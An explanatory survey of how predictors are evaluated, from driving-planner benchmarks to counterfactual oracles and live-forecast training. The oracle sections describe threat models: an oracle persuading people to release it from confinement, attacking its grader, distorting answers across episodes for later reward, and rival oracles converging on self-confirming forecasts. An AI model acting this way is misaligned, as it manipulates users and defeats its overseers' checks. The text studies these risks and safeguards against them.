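In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well prediction error forecasts driving quality. They trained 45 models to predict an expert's steering angle from camera images, then had them drive in CARLA, a simulator with other cars and pedestrians. Each test consisted of 25 trips. In a town and weather that were new to the models, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, even after they dropped the half of the models with the largest errors.

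Adding test images from two side cameras helped more than any change to the error measure. These images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course, and including them raised the correlation to 0.77. With the forward camera alone, the best alternative measure, which only checked whether the model steered left, right or straight on, reached 0.65.

In tests by Codevilla and colleagues, two driving models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Turns take up little of a drive, so a serious mistake in one barely changes the average error. They also compared models that differed in one training choice at a time, and the model with the lowest squared error drove best in only 6 of 12 comparisons.

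### Rankings that reverse

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of score can rank planners in nearly opposite orders. They tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving, on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
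|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, with a learned continuation) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of any planner, although its inputs are only its own recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no data on other cars. In one scenario, it predicted the human's lane correctly but drifted off the road once it had to drive from its own predictions. IDM took a different lane from the human and drove safely, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop one. Open-loop scoring therefore misses drift and penalises good paths that the human did not take.

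A planner's open-loop score can have little to do with how well it drives. The simulated car steers using only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by keeping PDM-Closed's first two seconds and adding learned corrections to the rest. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing the closed-loop scores.

The planners' scores changed by at most four points when the other cars reacted, while the recorded human path lost 14 points. The planners replan throughout the episode, so they can adjust when the simulated drivers behave differently from the recorded ones. The human path is fixed, and the human chose it in response to what the other drivers actually did.

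### Four seconds of frozen traffic

nuPlan gives planners the exact positions of everything around them, so it can't test a planner that works from camera images. Once such a planner leaves the recorded route, the recording has no images of what it would see. *NAVSIM* (2024), by several of the same researchers, avoids the problem by consulting the planner only once. It receives real images from the recording and commits to a path for four seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

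The resulting score combines two conditions with a weighted average:

score = (no collision) × (on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A path that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 0.92, while one that leaves the road scores 0. A planner no longer loses points just for choosing a different lane than the human driver did.

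NAVSIM's developers compared its score with the results of 15-second closed-loop simulations of 151 planners, all of which received exact positions instead of images. NAVSIM's score tracked closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. Replacing the replayed cars with reactive ones in the closed-loop runs had little effect on this agreement. Extending the scored path from two seconds to eight improved the agreement, presumably because a longer path gives errors more time to appear.

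Frozen traffic is more realistic in short episodes because other drivers would have less time to react, but errors also have less time to compound. The planner's inputs never reflect its own mistakes. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the test does not model long-term interaction or compounding errors.

Log replay can also provide a training signal. A developer can simulate thousands of candidate paths through one recorded scene and score each one, as long as the other drivers would not have reacted to those paths. The winner of NAVSIM's 2024 competition learned to predict parts of the score for a set of candidate paths and used the predictions to choose among them. It later scored 91.3 out of 100 on NAVSIM's public leaderboard, where an older planner trained to imitate human paths scored 83.9.

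### Views rendered in advance

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) give the planner a second observation of the scene. Before testing any planner, they choose starting points around the position the human driver reached after four seconds. The points are spaced every half metre to either side, up to two metres, and every five metres along the road. Software reconstructs the scene in 3D from the recorded images and renders what a car's cameras would see from each point.

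The test then has two stages. The planner first plans four seconds from the real images and receives a score, s₁. It then plans another four seconds from every rendered view, and each of these plans receives its own score, sᵢ. The final score is

s₁ × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²),

where dᵢ is the distance between a view's starting point and the place where the planner's first path ended. With the default σ² of 0.1 and distances in metres, a view half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at the exact spot, and a view a metre away counts less than 1%. The score therefore depends mostly on how the planner would continue from roughly where its own first plan had taken it.

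Cao and colleagues compared these scores with eight-second closed-loop results for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, so the second stage reduced the unexplained variation from about 31% to 21%. Average distance from the human path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. The two-stage test runs the planner about 13 times per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop simulation, and the 13 runs can happen in parallel because the views already exist. With only about three rendered views per scene, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

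The views are frozen, but other vehicles react within each four-second stretch, following IDM. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The 83 planners worked from exact positions, so the correlation is not evidence about the rendered images.

Cao and colleagues tested the rendered images separately with a camera-based planner trained only on real images. The planner scored 62.3 on the real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions and 44.2 on rendered images from the new starting points. Rendering accounts for only 1.3 points of the drop, and distribution shift probably accounts for most of the rest. But some of the new starting points may be harder, since even PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions, left the road more often in the second stage.

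The benchmark's March 2026 leaderboard shows that scoring planners only from recorded positions can hide their weaknesses. From those positions, a small network that receives only its own motion and a left, right or straight-on command collided less and stayed on the road more than a baseline that holds its speed and direction, but it did worse than the baseline on both measures from the rendered positions. PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions, had the highest overall score, 56.6, and the best camera-based planner scored 54.5.

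Rendering takes one to two hours per scene, so most of the time spent on each sample comes before the first test. The stored views cover a limited area. If a planner's first path ends outside that area, the formula still gives nearly all the weight to the nearest view, even if the car would never have seen that view.

*SimScale* (2025) uses a similar method for training. It moves the car off its recorded path in a simulation where IDM cars react to it, then generates a demonstration of how to continue from there. These demonstrations provide some of the corrections that Ross and colleagues got by asking an expert. The resulting planner scored 53.2 on the same leaderboard.

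### What a frozen world teaches a predictor

In log replay, a planner gains nothing by trying to influence other drivers. If it forces its way into a gap, the car behind follows its recorded path regardless. In a reactive simulation with IDM, the car behind brakes hard, and the planner may make more progress by cutting in. That can reward the planner for influencing other drivers, much as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop rewarded recommenders for changing their users.

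Log replay also doesn't show how real drivers would respond to the planner. A planner trained only on it could learn that other drivers never make room, and wait too long to merge in dense traffic. Some collisions are artefacts too, because a replayed car can't brake when the planner's car slows in front of it. NAVSIM therefore doesn't penalise the planner for being hit from behind. Its developers acknowledge that this gives the scene behind the car little importance, so a planner could brake suddenly in front of another car with little effect on its score.

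Reactive simulation relies on an assumption about how people drive. IDM cars keep to the centre of their lanes and follow one formula, which Cao and colleagues list among their method's limits. They also do not claim that their scores predict performance on real roads. A high correlation with closed-loop scores shows agreement with a simulator, which may be wrong about how drivers react.

The same trade-off applies to any predictor whose answers people act on, such as a trading model scored on archived market prices.

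Compounding error affects only some predictors. A forecaster that gives a single probability has an episode of length one, so its errors cannot compound. A model that predicts a sequence from its own earlier predictions can drift as a planner does. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that has the same effect as a yes-or-no sequence in which each mistake reverses all later predictions until the next mistake. In that sequence, a model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous entry will get about 29 of 100 entries wrong, on average, when it relies on its own previous prediction instead.

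Researchers now often combine frozen and reactive tests. BLUE pairs NAVSIM with three benchmarks in CARLA. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) trains planners only on NAVSIM's data but also tests them in HUGSIM. This simulator renders new camera views as the car moves and makes surrounding vehicles react to the car.

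## The counterfactual oracle: hiding a random share of answers

A developer can't score a forecast of next year's profits against an archive, because nobody has recorded those profits yet. The developer can lock the forecast away until the results come in, but then nobody can use it. The counterfactual oracle is a compromise in which people read most of the answers and the developer scores only a small, random share that nobody reads.

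An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracle for the worst case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. If such an oracle could still earn reward after people had read its answer, it would always give an answer that led them to release it.

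### Two kinds of episode

Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, o. With a small probability, ε, the system hides the answer and nobody ever reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic grader waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle accordingly. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before people see the answer.

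In the terms of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the outcome in the same episode. The diagram has an arrow to the reward only when the system hides the answer, and in that case it has no arrow from the answer to the world.

The grader has to be able to score a hidden answer, which limits the questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answers to such questions are informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure and gives the grader the result. If hospitals tried only the treatments the oracle had publicly recommended, the hidden episodes would have no outcomes to score.

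### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Let E be the event of an erasure, and let I_E equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. Writing E(…) for an expected value, the expected reward for an answer o is

ε × E(S(F, o) | E).

The random draw does not depend on the answer, so the oracle cannot change ε. If S is the squared error with a minus sign, the expected reward becomes

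−ε × [(o − E(F | E))² + Var(F | E)].

As with the Brier score, the first term in the brackets is the answer's error and the second is the uncertainty about F. The oracle cannot lower the second term, because that term counts only when nobody has seen the answer. Whatever the value of ε, the best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

The oracle gets no extra reward for writing an answer that would persuade people to release it, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer.

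The same approach works for asking the oracle which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of suitable scores. These include the score that Chandak and colleagues later used for open-ended questions, without the bonus they added for correct answers. Under that score, an honest answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome.

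### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small simulated problem. The oracle, a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

0.7 × (profit if nobody reads the forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast).

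The network learns only from erasures, so it learns to forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. When people read that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A network trained on the answers people read would be learning from results that its own forecasts had influenced. If it raised its forecast to 7.8, the profit would be 8.88, and training would raise the forecast again. The forecast would settle where it equals the result, at f = 4.2 + 0.6f, which gives f = 10.5.

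| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Oracle's forecast | Profit once people read it | Squared error | Forecast that confirms itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.6 | 12.96 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| Average of all 26 companies | 12.5 | 16.25 | 19.1 | 21.9 |

During training, the oracle's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on the answers people read did not. Armstrong and O'Rourke plot the second error without stating its final value. The 19.1 in the table and the self-confirming forecasts are calculated from their formula. A company that would earn h ends up earning 1.3h, so the squared error is 0.09h². The average of h² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1.

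The experiment shows which target the oracle learns. It doesn't test resistance to manipulation, because a network this small cannot plan and each company has only one self-confirming forecast. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, three forecasts each matched the resulting probability, so a forecaster scored on its published answers could choose among them.

Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) shows that the design does not need a reward. A model that predicts the next item in a sequence can read the history of past questions, answers and outcomes, with a special message marking each erasure. The developer then asks for the best prediction on the assumption that the current answer will also be erased. Armstrong suggests comparing this with the model's prediction without that assumption, to see how far the answer could influence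 the outcome. For the company worth 6, the model would predict 6 with the assumption and 10.5 without it. He adds that the prediction with the assumption is much easier to interpret, because finding a self-confirming prediction requires a good understanding of how the world reacts.

### Is a forecast for nobody useful to anybody?

An investor who reads "6" and then sees the company earn 7.8 may feel misled. Publishing 7.8 instead would not help, since the company would then earn 8.88. But for some questions, people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that turn out to be wrong because somebody acted on them. A city that asks how many homes a flood will destroy wants to know how many it would destroy without a warning, so that it can decide whether to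 build a wall.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers are based on the premise that nobody learns them. That premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer, and people consult oracles to act on the answers. Heitzig thinks the danger is in letting the oracle choose among several self-confirming answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each become accurate once her investors had read them, so by picking one, the oracle would decide her company's chance of success.

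Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, set by a rule that leaves it no choice. For a simple question about a probability, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from what the probability would be if the oracle gave no answer to the self-confirming value that repeated questioning would reach. For the company worth 6, the range would be 6 to 10.5 if people reacted to a range much as they react to a single forecast.

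The range is more informative than 6 alone for someone deciding whether to invest, but it is harder to train an oracle to give one. Heitzig cites earlier work showing that proper scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting ranges, and his method assumes an estimate of what would happen after each possible answer is already available. The counterfactual oracle needs no such estimate. It also has no choice between answers, since E(F | E) has only one value, so Heitzig's objection counts against the usefulness of its answers more than their safety.

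### What each scored answer costs

If the system hides and scores each answer with probability ε, people have to ask N/ε questions on average to collect N scored answers.

Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 questions in their first training run on Polymarket. The table shows what it would take to collect that many hidden answers from a service that receives 1,000 questions a day.

| Share of answers hidden | Questions needed | Days of questions |
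|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

The last hidden answer can't be scored until its outcome is known. Armstrong and O'Rourke's training graph omits this delay because its horizontal axis counts only episodes with an erasure.

In every row, 10,000 people go without an answer. Hiding a smaller share lowers each person's chance of losing an answer, but it takes longer to reach the same total. A developer with few questions and slow outcomes, such as a bank waiting years to see who defaults, may never collect enough cases.

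Armstrong and O'Rourke use a single random draw to decide whether to hide the answers to a whole batch of questions, then add up the scores. This reduces the number of draws but not the number of questions. A developer can also use each hidden question's outcome to score other models' forecasts, since the outcome determines the score of any forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the planning world, the model of the world that the oracle uses to choose its answer. People could then read every real answer, but the oracle would depend on that model being right about what happens when nobody reads an answer. Hidden episodes are the most direct way to check this.

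### Choosing the training episodes after the answer

Developers usually train a model on labelled examples collected beforehand. These may be out of date by the time the model is used, or contain coincidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes choosing the training examples at random from the questions people ask, and only after the model has answered. If the model cannot predict which questions will be chosen, it cannot treat them differently from the rest. Good behaviour on the chosen questions is then strong evidence of good behaviour on all the questions people ask.

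Christiano wrote this about systems that imitate human judgement, where a person labels a small share of cases. Dai (2019) connected it to Armstrong and O'Rourke's design in the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. "Online" means the model keeps learning while in use, so it can adjust as the world changes. Dai also requires that the answer stay isolated until someone has produced the label. People producing the label may look at the question but not the answer.

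Because the hidden answers are chosen at random, their score equals, on average, the score that all the answers would have received if nobody had read any of them. It doesn't measure the accuracy of published answers. In the company experiment, the oracle's error was zero on hidden answers and 19.1 on published answers, even though the hidden ones were a fair sample. Random selection removes the distribution shift caused by old or unrepresentative questions, but not the shift caused by people reacting to published answers.

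Questions don't all need the same chance of having their answers hidden. A developer might hide answers to urgent questions less often, just as a hospital might put a smaller share of its urgent patients in a holdout group, whose doctors do not see a risk score. The developer would then have to give more weight to the prediction scores from urgent questions, as in inverse propensity scoring. If the system never hid the answers to some type of question, there would be no scores for that type.

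Christiano thinks most systems don't need the full procedure, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose training examples with a cryptographically secure random number generator. He values it mainly as a limiting case. If it remains sound for a very capable model, a less demanding approximation may be good enough for ordinary ones. Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a change. With 1,000 questions a day and a 1% chance of hiding each answer, it would receive only about ten scores a day to adjust with, each delayed until the outcome is known.

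### What historical data leaves open

Closed questions avoid these drawbacks, and language-model forecasters have been trained on them. But they never include a case in which the model's answer would normally have reached the people who determine the outcome. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson, Treutlein and colleagues argue that historical data therefore leaves the model's behaviour underspecified, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well but lead to different behaviour later.

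One such rule is to predict what will happen if nobody hears the answer, and another is to predict what will happen after people hear it. Both give the same forecast for a closed question, such as one about an election held last year, so no amount of training on closed questions would distinguish them. But for next year's profit at the company worth 6, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 10.5.

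In a hidden live episode, the question looks like any other from a user, and people will read the answer in nearly all such cases. A model that follows the second rule forecasts 10.5. If the system then hides that forecast, the company earns 6 and the squared error is 20.25, so each hidden forecast pushes the model towards the first rule. Some of this benefit disappears if a developer reuses the question a year later to train another model, because the new model may be able to tell from the date that nobody can act on the answer any more.

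Hudson and colleagues give a reason to think that historical training might turn out well anyway. To do best under a proper score on closed questions, a model only has to estimate the probabilities and report them. Choosing a report by how it would influence the outcome takes an extra calculation that brings no benefit in training, so training may favour the simpler rule. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 80% would make the probability 80%, and publishing 30% would make it 30%. The expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.21, and lower is better, so a model that chose its report to get the best score would publish 80%. A model that only reports its estimates wouldn't use those scores to choose between the two forecasts. Something else would determine which one it published, and Hudson and colleagues don't know what.

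In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rely on fixed data and try to show that what the data leave open in the predictor's answers is harmless. They would train a predictor to approximate the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data). Nothing that happens after people read its predictions would enter the training or influence which later predictors the developers select. A seriously dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and that training does not directly favour them.

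Their mathematical bound depends on that rarity and on assumptions about training that nobody has tested on a working system. For example, they specify what the dataset-preparation step must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it. Hidden episodes would supply direct evidence on live questions, but would require N/ε questions. Developers could combine the two approaches, using fixed data for most of the training and a smaller number of hidden answers to check which rule the model has learned.

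### Asking again

When the system hides an answer, people will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Suppose the first oracle's answer is hidden and someone asks a second oracle the same question. If people read the second answer, it changes the outcome used to score the first. The first oracle then learns E(F | E₁), the expected value of F when only its own answer is hidden. The developer wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value when nobody reads either answer.

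The company example shows how much this matters. Say that people ask again after a share s of erasures, that they read the new answer, and that it comes from the same model. The average recorded profit for the company worth 6 is then

(1 − s) × 6 + s × (4.2 + 0.6f).

Training that treats recorded profits as fixed targets settles where f equals this average. The forecast is 6.2 if people ask again a tenth of the time, 7.3 if they do so half the time, and 10.5 if they always do. Asking again routinely therefore defeats the design completely, even though the system hid every answer it scored.

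A rule against repeating questions is also hard to enforce. Hudson and colleagues point out that users can rephrase a question or split it into parts, and that the answer to one question can reveal the hidden answer to another. For example, a user who can't learn a company's profit might ask about its revenue and costs.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, suggested training the oracle to assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then base every answer on a world in which the system hides the answer n times in a row, which has a probability of εⁿ if ε is the chance of hiding it once. When ε is 1%, this happens three times in a row only once in a million attempts, and by then the frustrated user may be behaving very oddly.

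Armstrong would rather lower ε and keep the ban. Fewer people would then lose an answer and be tempted to ask again. But lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% requires ten times as many questions, and each person who loses an answer is just as tempted as before.

### Oracles that predict one another

The same problem arises when different companies run their own oracles. Hudson and colleagues imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have one and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. If the first forecast would not come true once published, the second oracle accounts for its effect and forecasts something different, so the first has to adjust, and this stops only when they reach a forecast that would come true once published.

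Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company worth 6, and investors react to the average of the forecasts they can see. When one oracle's system hides its answer, investors usually still see the other's. With independent draws and a hiding probability of 1%, both forecasts settle at

f = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6f),

which gives 10.4, almost the same as the 10.5 that a single oracle would reach if people read every answer. Neither company has broken its own rules.

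A commenter on Dai's post noted that the oracles could avoid this by sharing the random draw. Both systems would then hide their answers to a question at the same time, and in the example both forecasts would return to 6. Rival companies would have to recognise when they had received the same question and agree not to publish their answers, and everyone else with an influential forecasting system would have to join in.

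Hudson and colleagues consider other imaginary worlds for the oracle to predict. In a world where this oracle doesn't exist, people who want an answer would presumably build another one, and the problem returns. A world where no oracle can exist avoids this, but it might be too different from the real one for predictions about it to be useful. Nobody can create such a world for a random one per cent of questions, so nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it.

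They suggest that when the system hides an answer, it could publish the output of a basic forecasting rule instead. The oracle would then learn to predict what happens when people read that output. If the rule forecast the average profit of 12.5 for every company, the company worth 6 would earn 4.2 + 7.5 = 11.7 in the scored episodes, whatever the oracle had answered. The oracle would learn to forecast 11.7, and once people read that forecast, the company would earn 11.2. Across all 26 companies, the mean squared error on published answers would fall from 19.1 to 15.0. People would also have less reason to ask again. The calculation assumes that people trust the simple rule as much as the oracle, which they may not. Hudson and colleagues also warn that the oracle must have no control over which rule the developer chooses.

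### Attacks on the grader

An automatic grader scores each hidden answer without any person reading it, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if nothing in the answer can manipulate the grader. Dai at first thought this would be easy to arrange. The grader would store the answer in an isolated system and, once it had the outcome, calculate the distance between two numbers.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the grader is a physical machine, and that an oracle looking for the highest reward would also look for ways to interfere with it. Making the grader hard to attack amounts to confining a hostile system, which the design was supposed to avoid. Dai asked whether the risk wasn't still much smaller than with a grader that reads the answer before producing the label. He later added a note to the post saying the exchange had changed his mind.

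Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model to reduce its errors and does not search for ways to attack the grader. The danger would come from a model that had acquired the goal of attacking the grader for some other reason. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, in which the trained model pursues a different objective from the one used to train it.

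Dai then described two models that training could not distinguish. One tries to reduce the real distance between its answer and the outcome, and the other tries to reduce the grader's score for that distance. They give the same answers in episodes where neither can attack the grader, so they receive the same scores. Even the first model could be dangerous. If it found a way to affect the world other than through its answer, it could reduce the real distance by changing the outcome. Dai concluded that the developer needs a model that reduces its error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does. He thought this was a rather unnatural kind of system for training to produce.

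The practical risk looks small for a forecasting model that outputs one number. The grader can record the outcome before it opens the file with the answer, a number between 0 and 100 offers little room for an attack, and simple arithmetic can score it. Free-text answers are riskier, especially if the grader is a language model, because the grader must read the text to judge whether its predictions came true.

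Dai also lists a threat that would remain even if the answer were completely isolated. The oracle may predict that someone hostile will gain control of the grader, or of the grader's source of outcomes, before the result arrives. The best-scoring answer would then be whatever that person intends to reward.

### When a model looks beyond the current episode

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter suggested that the oracle could answer every question with the message that would get it released. However rarely people read its answers, someone eventually would, and the oracle would then collect the highest reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic. The oracle's episode ends before anyone reads the message, so a system that maximises reward within the episode gains nothing from what happens next. The commenter asked whether this assumed that the oracle would behave well.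 Armstrong answered that the developer defines the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time.

Researchers call a model myopic if it considers only the current episode. Hiding the scored answers is not enough if the oracle is not myopic. Such an oracle could distort an answer that people will probably read, either to get easier questions later or to make the world more predictable before the next erasure. Hudson and colleagues note that a model minimising its total error might even try to stop people from asking questions.

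Changing the hiding probability ε doesn't remove the incentive to distort answers. Suppose the oracle moves an answer away from its honest forecast by d, and this lowers its squared error by g on each of M later questions. Because the grader scores each answer only with probability ε, the distortion reduces expected reward by εd² on the first question and raises it by about εMg on the later ones. The ε cancels, so the oracle gains whenever Mg is greater than d². For example, if a distortion of 1 lowers squared error by 0.01 on each later question, the gain exceeds the loss after about 100 questions.

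Whether training produces such a model depends on the method. A commenter, Ofer, described an extreme case in which the developer randomises all of a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. After a long time, the surviving model will be one that keeps succeeding, and it may do so by arranging its own future successes. Christiano replied that this procedure ignores the boundaries between episodes, and that most commonly used methods are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode.

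Dai argued that gradient descent should even remove a tendency to plan across episodes, because a model that gives up accuracy now for accuracy later has a larger error now. Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, was less confident. He argued that a model that plans within an episode may keep planning past its end, because a general habit of planning is easier to learn than one that stops when the episode does. His argument is strongest for systems that take many steps per episode, since an oracle that gives one forecast has no steps to plan over.

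Hudson and colleagues think myopia is more likely than not to emerge by default, but that training on historical data does nothing to encourage it and nobody can yet test for it reliably. They add that even a myopic oracle may cause trouble if it treats its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles will choose. It might accept a slightly worse score on the current question because all their questions would be easier if every oracle made the same choice.

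An outer loop can reward planning across episodes even if each training step does not, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Hiding the scored answers does not prevent this if a company compares counterfactual oracles that serve separate groups of customers, because each oracle's published answers still influence its own group. To prevent it, the company would have to score every oracle on the same questions from the same customers, with the answers hidden, and publish only one oracle's answers to the other questions.

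## FutureWorld: live forecasts stored until the event resolves

The counterfactual oracle hides only a small share of its answers because people want to read the others. Nobody needs a model's answers while it is still in training, so a developer can store all of them until the outcomes are known. *FutureWorld*, from April 2026, describes a training system that does this. Each evening, a language model forecasts events due the next day. The following evening, the system looks up what happened, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model.

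### One evening's questions

The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, harmful or impossible to settle from public evidence, which leaves about 2,047 a day on average. The system then groups these by subject, clusters similar ones and keeps 500, so that no subject or type of question dominates.

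At 20:00, the model receives the questions. It makes four separate attempts at each, and must search the live web at least once per attempt before giving a probability. The system stores each attempt as a trajectory, a record of the question, the searches, their results and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day, source-specific programs fetch the outcomes, and the system fills in each trajectory's reward, which is the negative Brier score. An answer that isn't a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward. The system then updates the model with GRPO, treating the search queries as the model's actions but excluding the search results because the model didn't write them.

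### What eight days of training achieved

The researchers trained three small open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days in a row. They then tested nine versions of each model, the original and one from each day, on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved with training. They plot these results with 95% bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data many times, but describe the gains in words without giving numbers.

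Small gains are hard to distinguish from noise. If the Brier scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 500 questions has a 95% interval of about ±0.022, nearly as large as the 0.025 gain that Turtel and colleagues achieved in 2025. Testing every version on the same questions removes some of this noise, but these tests all ran on one day, and a warm front can change the answers to many temperature questions at once.

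The researchers also tested the models for five days on up to 50 questions a day, including multiple-choice and numerical ones. All three models improved, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But daily scores on this benchmark vary a lot. GPT-5.4 with web search scored 38.7, 47.4, 28.6 and 21.7 out of 100 on four consecutive days in May.

Another version of the paper lists the three models' results for a single day. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 13.6 to 34.5 and the 3-billion-parameter model from 0 to 43.7, while the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 55.0 to 52.1. The smallest model initially scored zero on every type of question, even those with only two options, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format. Some of its gain may therefore have come from learning the format.

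A model can also improve by learning how often questions from each template resolve "yes". If the day's high falls inside a narrow temperature band 15% of the time, always answering 50% scores 0.25 and always answering 15% scores 0.13. Knowing that base rate would help with tomorrow's weather questions but not with a question about a ceasefire. The models improved in most subjects, so no single template explains the gains.

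### Questions lost before scoring

Over five days, the system could not retrieve an outcome on time for an average of 35.65% of the questions. Some sources published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. FutureWorld discards these questions, which leaves about 322 of the 500 and wastes more than 700 of the 2,000 attempts each day.

Eight days therefore provide about 2,600 scored questions, somewhat more than Afifi and colleagues used. Collecting 10,000 scored questions, as many as in Turtel and colleagues' first run, would take 31 days and about 15,500 questions in total. A counterfactual oracle that hides 1% of its answers would need a million questions (N/ε) to collect the same number, but people could read the other 99% of its answers.

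Discarding questions can also bias the forecasts. Suppose 30% of the events in the questions happen, and the system retrieves the outcome on time for 90% of those but only 53% of the rest. It would keep about 64% of the questions, as FutureWorld does, but the event would have happened in 42% of the questions it kept. A model trained on them would learn to forecast 42% when the true rate is 30%, and it would look perfectly calibrated on the kept questions.

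Many sources, such as weather services, publish a figure whichever way the question resolves. If they publish late, the training data loses some subjects without favouring "yes" or "no". The developer could check for lost subjects and for a bias towards either answer by fetching the missing outcomes a week later and comparing them with the ones that arrived on time. The researchers acknowledge that discarding questions after one failed attempt wastes useful data, and leave a better method to future work.

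Next-day questions also give little practice at forecasting further ahead. A model can often answer them from the latest measurement or headline. Predicting whether a law will pass within six months depends more on knowing how often similar laws pass and on anticipating events that haven't happened yet. FutureWorld could store six-month forecasts, but the first reward would arrive six months later, and the model would have changed in the meantime.

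### How stored forecasts grow stale

Some off-policy bias occurs even with next-day questions. New questions arrive at 20:00, half an hour before the system fetches the previous day's outcomes. If the model starts work immediately, it answers Tuesday's questions before it has learned from Monday's. By the time Tuesday's outcomes come in on Wednesday, the update from Monday's questions has already changed the model, so Tuesday's trajectories come from an older policy than the one in training.

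Developers correct for this with an importance ratio. For a stored response y to an input x, it is

ρ = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x),

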